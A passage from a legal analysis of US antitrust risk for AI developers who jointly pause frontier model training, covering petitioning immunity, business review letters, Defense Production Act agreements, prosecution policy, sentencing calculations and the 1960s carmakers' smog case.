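Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a pause, even if they expect to profit from it. The rule clearly covers the July employees' letter, and it would also cover joint lobbying for the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Lau and colleagues say the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could help Anthropic campaign for this without antitrust risk, even though the law might keep a competitor's product off the market. Fortune reports that even the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

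The protection does not extend to companies that impose the restraint themselves while they wait for a law. The lawyers in *Trial Lawyers* argued that their boycott was petitioning, because they wanted the city to raise their pay by law. The Court disagreed because the lawyers were already restraining trade to pressure the city into passing that law. In the railroads' case, the restraint would have come from the law they were asking for.

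A private agreement to stop training "until Congress acts" falls on the lawyers' side of that line, because the agreement itself would keep models off the market from the first day, whether or not Congress ever acted. It would not become a petition even if the executives believed that the danger was months away and legislation years away.

Lobbying meetings can also produce evidence of an illegal agreement. Suppose policy staff from three developers meet to agree on amendments to a bill, and one of them says their company will delay its next training run until the vote if the others do too. *Noerr-Pennington* protects the work on the amendments, but prosecutors could still bring charges over an agreement to delay training runs.

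### A letter from the Antitrust Division

Companies can ask the Antitrust Division in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Under the Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, they write to the head of the Division and disclose everything relevant, including complete copies of the operative documents and a detailed statement of any oral understandings. After any further investigation, the Division can say what it currently intends to do, decline to answer, or take some other position.

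The Division reviews only proposed conduct, so developers would have to ask before they committed to a pause. The rule forbids oral clearances, so a company can rely only on a signed letter, and the letter covers only the companies that joined the request. When the Division responds, it makes the request and its answer public.

The wait for a reply could be a problem. The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* sets a target of 60 to 90 days for joint ventures and information exchanges if the companies supply a long list of material at the outset. For joint ventures, the list includes any restrictions on the participants' ability to compete with the venture and all documents that discuss the venture's legality under antitrust law. A pause does not fit either category very well. Even on this faster schedule, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would be over before the Division replied.

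A favourable business review letter does not bind the Division. It gives only the Division's intention on the date of the letter, and the Division "remains completely free" to act differently. But according to the rule, where companies made full and true disclosure and the Division stated that it did not intend to bring an action, it "has never exercised its right to bring a criminal action".

That record is less reassuring than it sounds. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010) shows that the wording dates from 1977, and it describes past practice without promising anything. People who run ordinary cartels also don't write to the Division for permission, so it may rarely have had occasion to depart from that practice.

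Still, a favourable letter would make a conviction very unlikely. Developers could use it to support the due process defence, since the responsible official would have written it knowing the facts. Prosecutors might object that the Division had stated only its intentions and had never called the pause legal. A judge would probably not accept that as a reason to punish what the developers did before the Division changed its position. If the Division withdrew the letter, however, the developers would have to end the pause quickly.

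Developers who asked, were refused and went ahead anyway would be worse off than if they had not asked. The Division can keep whatever they submit and use it "for all governmental purposes". Prosecutors would start with a copy of the agreement and good evidence that the developers knew of the Division's doubts.

The procedure has been available again since the summer. According to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay announced on 8 July that the Division would restart it. No developer is publicly known to have requested a letter about a pause, though the Division would normally keep a request confidential until it responded.

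General guidelines could reassure companies that never wrote to the Division. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the Division and the FTC in May to write safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work into their new collaboration guidelines. Developers could rely on such guidelines much as the chemical company relied on the Army Corps' regulations. But the institute emphasized sharing information and reducing risks, and a safe harbour for those activities might well not cover an agreement to stop training.

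### An agreement under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the *Defense Production Act*, a 1950 law on mobilizing industry, provides an antitrust defence. The president can invoke the section after finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. Officials can then bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. Under the Act, national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could plausibly invoke section 708 over models that help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

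Before the agreement can take effect, the official who sponsors it must certify in writing that it is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must then find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor a solution without an agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. This finding would be the hardest step for a pause, because the Attorney General would have to explain why joint testing, or separate decisions to stop, would not be enough.

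A company has a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under state law, if it proves that it followed the statute's rules, that the approved agreement covered what it did, and that the government actively supervised the agreement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. This protection is much broader than that of a business review letter, which doesn't stop private plaintiffs, the states or the FTC from bringing cases.

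The president must also have initiated the agreement. Developers could not sign a private pact in January and have officials adopt it in March, or at least the defence would not cover what they did in between. The defence does cover steps taken to develop an agreement the president has initiated, so executives could safely negotiate the terms of a pause if they followed the rules for meetings.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Secretary to seek agreements with nuclear fuel companies under the same section. Both uses were meant to increase production. The text of section 708 does not expressly rule out an agreement to produce less, but that would be an unfamiliar use of the law.

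Miller writes that several existing legal routes offer developers different degrees of protection and oversight. Section 708 offers about as much of both as they could get without a new law. It also weakens the case for an informal deal, because a prosecutor could repeat the point from *Socony-Vacuum* that Congress had provided a way to get immunity and the companies had ignored it.

### A legal duty to stop

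A federal statute that required developers to stop would leave prosecutors with no agreement to charge. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where landlords argued that rent control was price-fixing. The city alone had set the maximum rents, and landlords did not conspire with the city or each other by complying with the limits.

A legal duty to pause would protect developers only for doing what it required. If Congress set a threshold and four developers privately agreed to stop well below it, prosecutors could still charge them for agreeing to the extra restriction. Developers would also need to be careful about agreeing on how to read an ambiguous rule, particularly if they chose the reading that saved them the most money.

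A legal duty to hold back a model can be narrow. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, a court order would block one developer's model without requiring competitors to hold back similar ones. A side agreement among competitors to do so would carry the same antitrust risk as it does now.

A state could also impose a pause. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the Sherman Act does not restrain a state's own actions. But a state cannot simply declare a private cartel lawful. When private companies make the decisions, later cases exempt them only if the state has clearly stated a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises their conduct.

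### What Washington had offered by December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

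None of the Accord's reported commitments concerns antitrust or the pace of development. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. It therefore does not impose the legal duty that would protect a pause, and it lacks the findings that section 708 requires.

The Accord would help developers accused of conspiring over audits, because an official at the highest level of government witnessed it. It would not help developers accused of conspiring to pause, and prosecutors might even quote it against them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer would struggle to argue that it had understood those terms as permission to stop.

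A more realistic danger is that officially approved meetings lead to an unapproved agreement. The oil companies laid the groundwork for their buying programme at a follow-up meeting of the committee that Arnott had set up at the government's request. AI developers now have official reasons to discuss audits and safety controls, and they could move on to release dates without anyone noticing.

Congress came closer to offering real protection. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in the 2026 negotiations over the annual defence policy bill. Congress was still fighting over other parts of the bill on 12 November, according to Ioanes (2026) in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. No AI exemption appeared to have become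 law by early December, but that could change quickly because Congress usually passes the bill around the end of the year.

Even if the exemption passed, it might not cover a halt. Law360 describes the exemption that the companies later sought for a coordinated slowdown as broad, which suggests that a narrow one would not have been enough. Such exemptions can be narrow. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, but still barred companies from fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging information about future competitive plans. A developer's schedule for its next training run is fairly obviously a future competitive plan.

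An exemption would clearly protect a pause that began after it took effect, but developers that had already paused would want Congress to say explicitly that it covered them too.

### Five years and the next administration

The five-year limit on bringing charges may start later than the day developers sign an agreement. In *United States v. Kissel* (1910), a case about sugar refiners, the Supreme Court held that an antitrust conspiracy can last as long as its members keep cooperating to maintain the result. A pause requires such continued cooperation, because it ends as soon as the developers start training again.

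If developers stopped training at the beginning of February 2027 and resumed at the end of July, the Division would have until the end of July 2032 to indict them. A new president takes office in January 2029, so officials who had no part in tolerating the pause would have about three and a half years to prosecute the developers. Those officials might have campaigned against the AI companies, or might believe that the country lost its lead over China because of the pause.

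The earlier officials' silence would not stop later officials from prosecuting. Even a written assurance may give little protection, as a dispute between the Division and the National Association of Realtors shows. In 2020 the Division settled with the association and sent it a letter saying that it had closed an investigation into some of the association's rules. The next year, under a new president, the Division withdrew from the settlement and demanded documents about the same rules. The association argued that the Division had broken its promise, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that promising to close the investigation did not bar the Division from reopening it. This was a civil investigation, but courts would probably read a vague assurance about a pause just as literally.

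Some kinds of approval would still protect the developers under a later administration. A new president could end a section 708 agreement, but the developers would keep their defence for what they had done while it was in force. If officials withdrew a clear written assurance, the due process defence would similarly cover what the developers had done before then. A signed promise not to prosecute is enforceable against the government, though often only against the office that signed it. A president could also pardon the executives before leaving office, and no successor could undo that. But a pardon covers only offences already committed, so the executives could still face charges for continuing the pause afterwards.

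## Which antitrust cases the Division charges as crimes

The Justice Department's most general published rule on which antitrust cases to charge as crimes is in the Justice Manual, its handbook for prosecutors. The manual's page on the antitrust statutes, the Justice Department's *7-2.000*, gives price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation as examples of the per se agreements that the department prosecutes. The examples do not include agreements to produce less, but the list is not exhaustive. An older handbook for US attorneys, the Justice Department's *Title 7 Antitrust Division* (1997), told them to watch for collusion among competitors that might have the effect of "restricting output", and described it as criminal. So the Division could probably charge developers over a pause without changing its written policy.

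### When the Division prefers a civil case

The Division's own manual was more specific. In the 2008 edition, which the Justice Department made public, the Division said it would treat some offences that courts had historically called per se illegal as civil matters. It also listed four situations in which a criminal case might be inappropriate even though the conduct looked per se illegal:

- The case law is unsettled.
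- The case raises "truly novel" issues of law or fact.
- Earlier decisions by prosecutors may reasonably have caused confusion.
- Clear evidence shows that the people involved did not know or appreciate the consequences of what they were doing.

It is unclear whether the Division still uses this list. In January 2020 the Justice Department's *Division Manual* page had the full text. By May 2025 the Department had replaced it with a notice that the manual was "undergoing revision", which was still there in March 2026. The antitrust part of the Justice Manual has no equivalent list, but it doesn't contradict the old one, and a sensible prosecutor would probably ask the same questions without a manual. Defendants could not have enforced the list anyway, because the manual expressly gave them no rights.

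Defence lawyers could still use it to argue against an indictment. Under *7-3.000*, the Justice Manual's chapter on criminal antitrust enforcement, lawyers who get a meeting with prosecutors before an indictment can raise policy objections as well as legal ones. Senior officials may also hear those objections if the case has significant policy implications. The policy question comes up earlier too, when officials receive a request for a grand jury investigation and consider whether the Division would be likely to prosecute if the evidence turned out as expected.

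The developers' best argument would be that the law is unsettled, because no court has decided whether a joint halt in training is per se illegal. This argument would help them most if the pause were run by an auditor and triggered by a failed test, and much less if they had agreed to keep finished models off the market.

The developers would also have a decent argument that a pause is novel, at least if an outside auditor decided when it began and ended. But prosecutors could respond that it isn't "truly" novel, since every cartel is new in some respect.

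Developers would find it harder to show that earlier prosecutors caused confusion. They could argue that companies had little reason to expect prison for restricting research, because the Division brought only a civil suit when carmakers jointly held back smog controls, but that suit is more than fifty years old. The withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines in 2024 left companies with less guidance but did not quite mislead them.

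The developers' defense would be weakest on whether they appreciated the consequences. Amodei's request for a waiver and OpenAI's questions to Congress suggest that they saw the legal risk, and they could hardly deny knowing that a pause would delay better models.

The developers would not need to meet all four conditions, because the manual presented them as alternatives. A training-only pause with a serious testing programme would have a strong claim to civil treatment under the first two. But the manual described these only as situations in which a criminal case "may not be appropriate", so an official could acknowledge the uncertainty and still prosecute.

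A pause would be big enough to interest the Division. Under the 2008 manual, officials deciding whether a suspected crime was significant considered the amount of commerce, the area affected, the visibility of a prosecution and its value as a deterrent. They also considered how culpable the conspirators were, including how much they overcharged and whether they disciplined cheaters. A pause by four AI developers would rank high on nearly all of these factors except the overcharge. Penalties for secretly resuming training would count as disciplining cheaters.

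### An illegal agreement the Division did not charge

In March 2026 the Division chose not to prosecute a written agreement that it apparently considered illegal. Broadway Across America, which presents touring Broadway shows around the United States, renewed a contract in 2017 with a company that owned theatres. The theatre owner promised not to compete with Broadway Across America for certain touring shows in 44 American and Canadian cities, or within 75 miles of that company's venues. The promise lasted until July 2022.

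The Division investigated this as a crime but settled it with a non-prosecution agreement, in which the government promises not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions. In the Justice Department's *Broadway Across America Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the company admitted the facts and promised to improve its antitrust training. The Division said it chose not to prosecute because the company had cooperated fully, had made commitments about the future, had no criminal record, and had sought legal advice in good faith before signing.

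The Division also called any advice that such an agreement was legal "clearly erroneous" and said it was no defence to a Section 1 charge. The advice still helped the company persuade prosecutors not to bring that charge.

This is fairly encouraging for developers that put a pause in writing and consult antitrust lawyers first. The Division also promised not to charge the company's officers and employees, and the Justice Manual generally allows such a promise only in extraordinary circumstances. But Broadway Across America's lawyers seem to have approved its contract, whereas a lawyer asked about a mutual pause agreement might well say that it needed an exemption. An executive who signed despite that advice could not claim to have relied on counsel in good faith.

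The theatre contract was also legally awkward to prosecute. Crowell & Moring's *The Show Must Go On* (2026) points out that the promise was part of a vertical agreement, in which one company supplied shows to the other's theatres. The Division had already lost *Brewbaker* on appeal over an arrangement that similarly combined a supply relationship with competition. It did not give this as a reason for leniency, but prosecutors must have been aware of it. Developers in a pause would simply be competitors, so they could not count on prosecutors facing the same difficulty.

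### What the Division has charged recently

The Division brings few criminal cases for an agency that covers the whole economy. The table combines the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics*, which run to fiscal 2024, with 2025 figures from the department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Individuals charged | Companies charged | People sentenced to prison |
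|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 60 | 66 | 20 | 12 |
| 2021 | 25 | 29 | 14 | 0 |
| 2022 | 18 | 31 | 9 | 2 |
| 2023 | 9 | 22 | 2 | 21 |
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 27 | 29 | 5 | 13 |

From 2015 to 2024 the Division filed 271 criminal cases, 234 of them mainly under Section 1. Over those years it counted 239 wins, including guilty pleas, and 15 losses. Eight of the losses came in 2022 and 2023, when several no-poach prosecutions failed at trial.

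Officials have made a lot of the recent increase in prison time. According to Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions*, the number of prison days rose by more than 1,200% in fiscal 2025. The starting point was very low. Five people received an average of 150 days each in 2024, or 750 days in total, so an increase of that size implies roughly 9,750 days for thirteen people. One defendant in a violent conspiracy on the Mexican border received eleven years, about 4,000 days. If that sentence fell in fiscal 2025, it accounts for around two-fifths of the total. (Sidley also reports a 24% rise in cases filed, but the official counts of 20 and 27 give 35%.)

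The figures for 2026 are less complete. In February the Division had more than 180 criminal investigations under way, charges pending against fifteen defendants, and at least four major trials planned for the year. Procurement made up almost half of its docket, according to Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026).

Most of these cases are easy to explain to a jury. DLA Piper (2026) describes an indictment over sales of sports equipment to at least 44 public schools in Mississippi, in which the defendants allegedly supplied fake second quotes so that a chosen seller would win. A former roofing executive in Florida pleaded guilty to rigging bids the same way. In September a jury convicted Sioux Erosion Control, its vice president and an employee of fixing prices and rigging bids in a scheme that Smoak (2026) puts at $100 million. A published pause would not involve the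 deception common to these cases, in which buyers thought that sellers were competing when they were not.

The Division also charges large companies. Its penalties against the generic drug makers Teva and Glenmark exceeded $255 million, and the two companies had to give up a product line. A developer's size would not protect it, and Division policy is to prioritize charging senior executives.

### Has anyone faced charges for an output or research restriction?

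The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Accomplishments* lists the Division's criminal convictions and pending cases from December 2021 to January 2025. The entries concern prices, bids, markets, wages, monopolization and fraud, and none is for a pure output or research restriction. They are very short, so a price-fixing entry could involve an agreement to produce less, and the list doesn't cover charges since January 2025. Still, it suggests that a pause would be an unusual case for the Division's criminal staff.

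Some older criminal cases involved output limits. The lysine makers whose meetings the FBI filmed in the 1990s agreed on prices and on how much each company would sell. Archer Daniels Midland executives argued on appeal that the agreement on sales volumes was not per se illegal. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Andreas* (2000) because limiting sales is another way to raise prices.

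*Andreas* would help a prosecutor show that an agreement on quantity can be criminal even if it does not cover price. But the lysine makers were dividing up sales of a product they already made, to support prices they had fixed. To apply the case to a pause, prosecutors would have to extend its reasoning to products that do not yet exist, with no price agreement to show the restriction's purpose.

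### How the boundary has moved

The Division has recently brought criminal charges of kinds it had not used for decades. In early 2022 an official announced that the Division was ready to prosecute monopolization under Section 2 again, and Nathan Zito, the paving executive, pleaded guilty later that year. The Division counts this as the first criminal conviction for attempted monopolization in more than half a century. Ike Tomlinson, whose company supplied fuel trucks to wildfire crews, then became the first person since the 1970s to plead guilty to conspiracy to monopolize. The eleven-year sentence came from another monopolization investigation, into businesses that handled exports through a Texas border town.

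The Section 2 charges were more unusual than the conduct behind them. Zito had proposed dividing a market, Tomlinson had also rigged bids, and the border conspiracy involved violence. Most jurors would recognize these defendants as cheats or worse. Section 2 would be harder to use against executives who had published their agreement and lost money by keeping it. Prosecutors would also have difficulty proving the intent to monopolize that Section 2 requires, because a pause would give developers outside the agreement time to catch up.

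Still, the Division can bring new kinds of criminal cases without Congress amending the law, as it did with monopolization in 2022. Officials decided then to use a power they already had, and they could do the same with agreements that restrict output or research.

The Division's fullest recent explanation of where criminal enforcement begins is *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech about pricing software. Glad gave it to antitrust lawyers in San Francisco on 14 May 2026 as the acting official in charge of criminal enforcement. The main example was RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using information from competing landlords. The Division brought a civil suit against RealPage and settled it in November 2025. The settlement lets RealPage use rental data only if it is at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor oversees its compliance.

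Glad said this did not rule out criminal charges over pricing software. Charges would be "on the table" if prosecutors could prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors had agreed to fix prices, allocate markets or rig bids. Otherwise, the Division would use its civil powers. The most important question is whether the competitors agreed with each other. Lawyers compare such arrangements to a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its separate contracts with competing customers as the spokes, and any agreement among those customers as the rim. If there is no rim, courts generally judge the arrangement under the rule of reason.

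Under Glad's fairly broad account, competitors might form a rim by using the same system while understanding that it would use their confidential information to set each other's prices.

Developers considering an auditor-run pause should worry about hub-and-spoke conspiracy charges. The auditor would be the hub and each developer's contract a spoke, and prosecutors could argue that the developers' knowledge of each other's stopping rules was the rim. Prosecutors would have little basis for alleging a rim if the auditor tested each model without telling other developers to stop.

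Glad's approach also leaves less room to argue that a pause is novel. The 2008 manual treated novelty as a reason for prosecutorial restraint, whereas Glad said that newer software does not change how the law classifies an agreement. But the speech concerned prices, and every example involved competitors using shared information to replace their own pricing decisions. A safety pause is clearly an edge case, and Glad told the lawyers, "We are not looking for edge cases." Glad also expressly said that the speech did not preview a charging theory.

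The Division has continued to bring civil cases even when it thinks competitors manipulated prices together. At the end of June 2026, about six weeks after Glad's speech, the Justice Department (2026) and seventeen states filed a civil suit accusing major egg producers of coordinating to inflate a price benchmark. They sued civilly even though food prices were an enforcement priority and, as Axinn notes, a December 2025 presidential order had specifically mentioned criminal proceedings in the food industry. Since egg producers accused of inflating prices faced a civil suit, AI developers accused of jointly delaying a product have a reasonable chance of the same treatment.

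Prosecutors would easily learn of a pause. The developers might announce it, an employee might report it for a reward, or one developer might confess in exchange for leniency. Axinn expects prosecutors to keep searching civil complaints for leads, and *Buist* already contains one.

### What sentence the guidelines would suggest

If a jury convicted a developer and its chief executive, the judge would begin with the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. The judge would probably use Guideline 2R1.1, which covers price-fixing, bid-rigging and market-allocation agreements among competitors, because it is the closest match for a pause. The most important number is the volume of affected commerce, meaning the defendant's own sales of the goods or services that the violation affected.

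Suppose the developer sells $8 billion of access to its models each year and joins a six-month pause. If the judge counts all its sales during the pause, the affected commerce is $4 billion.

The company's base fine is 20% of that, or $800 million. The percentage is a shortcut that spares courts from calculating the actual harm. The Sentencing Commission estimated that price-fixers typically gain about 10% of the selling price and that their customers lose more than that. The judge then multiplies the base fine according to the company's culpability score. Every company starts with five points, and one with at least 1,000 employees gets four more if senior executives took part. Nine points produce multipliers of 1.8 and 3.6:

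- Minimum: $800 million × 1.8 = $1.44 billion
- Maximum: $800 million × 3.6 = $2.88 billion

The statutory cap of $100 million would normally prevent such a fine. An alternative cap allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss, but prosecutors would have to prove a gain or loss of $720 million to reach the bottom of the range. Under *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), a jury would have to find that amount beyond a reasonable doubt. Without that finding, the guideline fine is $100 million.

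The chief executive starts at offence level 12. Commerce of $4 billion adds 16 levels, for a total of 28. The top step began at $1.85 billion in the Commission's 2015 table, so $4 billion should remain above it even after an adjustment for inflation. For a first offender, level 28 means 78 to 97 months in prison. A clean record can take off two levels, lowering the range to 63 to 78 months.

An executive who organized the pause could face a much longer sentence. Leading a conspiracy with at least five participants adds four offense levels and rules out the reduction for a clean record. The resulting range of 121 to 151 months would exceed the statutory maximum of ten years, so the guideline sentence would be ten years. The suggested personal fine would be 1% to 5% of the affected commerce, or $40 million to $200 million, but the usual statutory cap is $1 million.

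A judge is unlikely to send an AI executive to prison for ten years over a sincere safety agreement. Judges can go below the guidelines, and the average prison term in the Division's cases did not exceed 456 days in any year from 2015 to 2024. The Sentencing Commission also wrote the guideline for agreements it described as almost always secret and having no purpose except to restrict output and raise prices. A published safety pause differs on both points. But the Justice Manual's guidance to prosecutors is that prison is usually appropriate in antitrust cases, and any plea negotiation would start from the guideline range.

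### Counting sales of a model that nobody trained

The $4 billion is the weakest part of this calculation. In an ordinary price-fixing case, the affected sales are those the conspirators made while fixing prices. A pause affects models that the developers did not train and therefore did not sell.

The developer could therefore argue that its affected commerce was zero. If that succeeded, the executive's offence level would stay at 12, which means 10 to 16 months instead of 78 to 97, and the company's base fine would be trivial. The Commission anticipated a similar problem in bid-rigging, where a company might agree to lose one contract in return for winning a later one and then fail to win it. It would then have no affected commerce despite the harm it helped cause. The Commission advised considering a sentence near the top of the range in such cases, so an executive in that position might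 get about 16 months.

Prosecutors would reply that the pause affected sales of existing models, because customers who would have switched to a better model kept paying for an old one, which may have stayed expensive because nothing replaced it. Courts have disagreed about how closely to examine this kind of claim. In *United States v. Hayter Oil* (1995), the Sixth Circuit counted all sales of the relevant products during the conspiracy. In *United States v. SKW Metals & Alloys* (1999), the Second Circuit counted only sales made while the conspiracy was having an effect.

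Even under the broader approach, a judge would have to decide which products counted and over what period. A developer might sell its most advanced model to businesses, a cheaper one to ordinary subscribers, and a small one that it would not have replaced even without the pause. A six-month pause might have no effect on sales in its first month, when no new model was due, but could leave later models six months behind for years.

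Prosecutors might prefer to count the revenue that the unreleased models would have earned, but the guideline refers to commerce that the defendant has done, and sales that never happened do not fit that description well. Many of those sales would also only be delayed, since developers would presumably release the models after the pause.

To seek a fine above the $100 million cap, the Division would have to prove an actual gain or loss, which would be harder still. It has done so when there were sales to examine. In its case against AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of display panels, a jury found that the conspirators had together gained at least $500 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a fine of that amount. Economists could compare what customers paid for panels with what they would have paid under competition. For a model that had not been trained, they would have to estimate how good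 it would have been, when it would have been released, what it would have cost, and how much customers would have benefited.

Asking for that estimate would also give the defence a reason to introduce the evidence prosecutors most wanted to exclude. If prosecutors told jurors that customers had lost $720 million by waiting, the defence could reply that the model might have been too dangerous to release, or might have caused losses of its own. The Division could avoid that argument by accepting the $100 million cap. It would still need a figure for affected commerce when the chief executive was sentenced, but the judge would decide that figure without a jury, and prosecutors would only have to show that theirs was more likely right than not.

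## How the Department handled earlier agreements defended as serving the public

The Division has never had to apply its charging rules to an AI pause, but it has dealt with other competitors who said their cooperation served the public. It brought a civil suit against the big American carmakers over smog, although its staff had wanted criminal charges. It also prosecuted the American Medical Association and, half a century later, three dentists in Arizona.

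### The carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s, the California chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. Carmakers had denied that cars polluted the air. After accepting that they did, the companies handed the problem to their trade association, and in 1955 they signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution controls royalty-free.

They presented this as a public service. A Chrysler vice-president said that year that although the industry was fiercely competitive, companies could sometimes solve a problem faster by sharing what they knew when the public interest was at stake.

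The Division's staff concluded that the carmakers were cooperating in order to go slowly. Their reasons are public because Phillip Burton, a California congressman, obtained what sources described as a confidential Justice Department memorandum and printed it in the Congressional Record (1971). In the memorandum, staff proposed charging the trade association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and several officials who had been active in the scheme.

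According to the memorandum, the companies' agreement went well beyond patents: no company would seek publicity for its own solution, all would announce any discovery on the same date, and none would install a device before a date they had all accepted. Minutes from 1955 recorded the view that "no one company should be in a position to capitalize upon" a solution. The manager of the association's patent department told the grand jury that, as far as he knew, no company had ever adopted a device on its own.

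For example, the companies delayed a cheap valve that controlled fumes from the crankcase, which caused about a quarter of a car's pollution. Military vehicles had used such valves for years to keep out mud and sand, and in 1959 General Motors found that they also cut pollution. The patent agreement did not cover the valve, so General Motors could have fitted it and advertised it. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to include it. They put the valve on 1961 models sold in California but did not install it nationally until the 1963 models, although engineers at Ford and General Motors had written that they could supply it for 1962.

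In 1964, Chrysler briefly departed from the carmakers' common timetable, which aimed to introduce exhaust controls on 1967 models. It supplied about 1,000 cleaner cars to Los Angeles County, and Ford then offered the county cleaner cars too. Staff took this as evidence of what competition would have done without the agreement. The other carmakers complained of a breach, and Chrysler returned to the timetable. Then California approved four devices from outside suppliers, which triggered a state law requiring exhaust controls on 1966 models. The carmakers met the earlier date with their own systems. Ford had been preparing for it privately while telling California that it was aiming for 1967.

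Staff investigated whether the carmakers had agreed to boycott outside suppliers' devices and decided that the evidence was too weak, partly because the carmakers' own systems were at least as good. Since staff rejected this accusation, their recommendation of criminal charges is harder to dismiss as overzealous.

### Why the Department sued instead

A grand jury spent eighteen months on the case without returning an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). On 10 January 1969, ten days before Richard Nixon became president, the Department filed a civil suit under Section 1. The Department accused the association and the four companies of conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them, but asked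 only for a court order to stop the alleged conspiracy.

Neither the memorandum nor the court's opinion explains why officials overruled the staff. Burton suspected that they were too polite to the car industry, and complained that "gentlemanly trustbusters" had dealt with it for too long. But there were also defensible reasons to prefer a civil case.

One was the Division's own policy, stated in 1967, of reserving criminal charges for wilful violations, meaning that the defendants had either broken a clear and established rule or known that they were breaking the law. The rule here was not very clear, because joint research is often useful and no court had held that an agreement to develop and introduce safety equipment together was illegal per se.

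The carmakers could also cite the federal government's encouragement to develop pollution controls jointly, which Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted. Official encouragement had not protected the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, but it might well have affected a jury.

A conviction would also have achieved little, because violating the Sherman Act was still a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $50,000, a negligible sum for General Motors. A court order could change how the industry behaved.

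The best argument for the staff's position was that the companies seem to have known about the legal risk. A trade association document from 1954 mentioned "very serious legal problems" with cooperating. A later one recorded an employee's explanation that the companies had amended their agreement in 1957 because of antitrust problems. Under the Division's own policy, this might have been enough to show wilfulness. So the Division probably chose a civil suit based on the whole case, and other officials could reasonably have chosen differently.

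The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, and the court entered the consent decree in October 1969. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), a summary in an environmental law reporter, the decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing. The court later approved a revised version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still without a trial or a finding of fact.

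The carmakers benefited greatly from not having to admit liability, because a consent decree, unlike a judgment after trial, gave other plaintiffs no prima facie evidence for their own suits. Several states, along with Los Angeles County and New York City, tried to intervene, mostly to block the settlement or to add an admission of liability. The judge refused to let them intervene but ordered the Department to keep the grand jury evidence so that these governments could ask for it later.

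### How far smog resembles a pause

This case is the closest American precedent for a joint pause. Direct competitors agreed on when to introduce a technology, not on its price, and pressured the company that moved first. They said they were doing this to solve a public problem. The Department chose a civil suit, so developers have a fairly good argument that it should treat a joint pause as a civil matter too.

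The most obvious difference is that the developers would be delaying something they considered dangerous, whereas the carmakers delayed pollution controls, so people in Los Angeles breathed dirtier air for longer. This helps the developers, because it would look odd for the Department to indict companies that were trying to reduce a danger when it did not indict companies whose agreement made one worse.

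However, that argument works only on officials who agree about the danger. An official who expects the next generation of models to cure diseases might think a pause resembles the smog case, with rivals agreeing to keep something valuable from the public.

Some safety agreements would resemble the smog case even more closely than a pause does. Suppose the developers pooled their research on preventing misuse and agreed that none of them would introduce a better safeguard until the others could match it. No developer would gain an advantage from safety, so none would have much reason to hurry. This is roughly what the staff accused the carmakers of doing.

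Another difference is less helpful to developers. The carmakers had a research programme that looked legitimate, and the staff had to find the agreement on dates in minutes and letters. If developers signed a mutual pause agreement, the restraint would be written in the document. A prosecutor who wanted to avoid a difficult trial in 1969 had the excuse that the restraint was mixed up with useful research, but prosecutors would not have that excuse for a pause that involved no joint research.

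The staff also treated the carmakers' civic speeches as evidence against them, because executives had boasted that the industry was acting together. A prosecutor could treat the AI executives' September 2026 posts the same way.

Even a civil case could do damage if it ended in a similar decree, because an order against sharing confidential information on safety techniques would prevent some of the most useful and least controversial joint work between developers.

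### The American Medical Association

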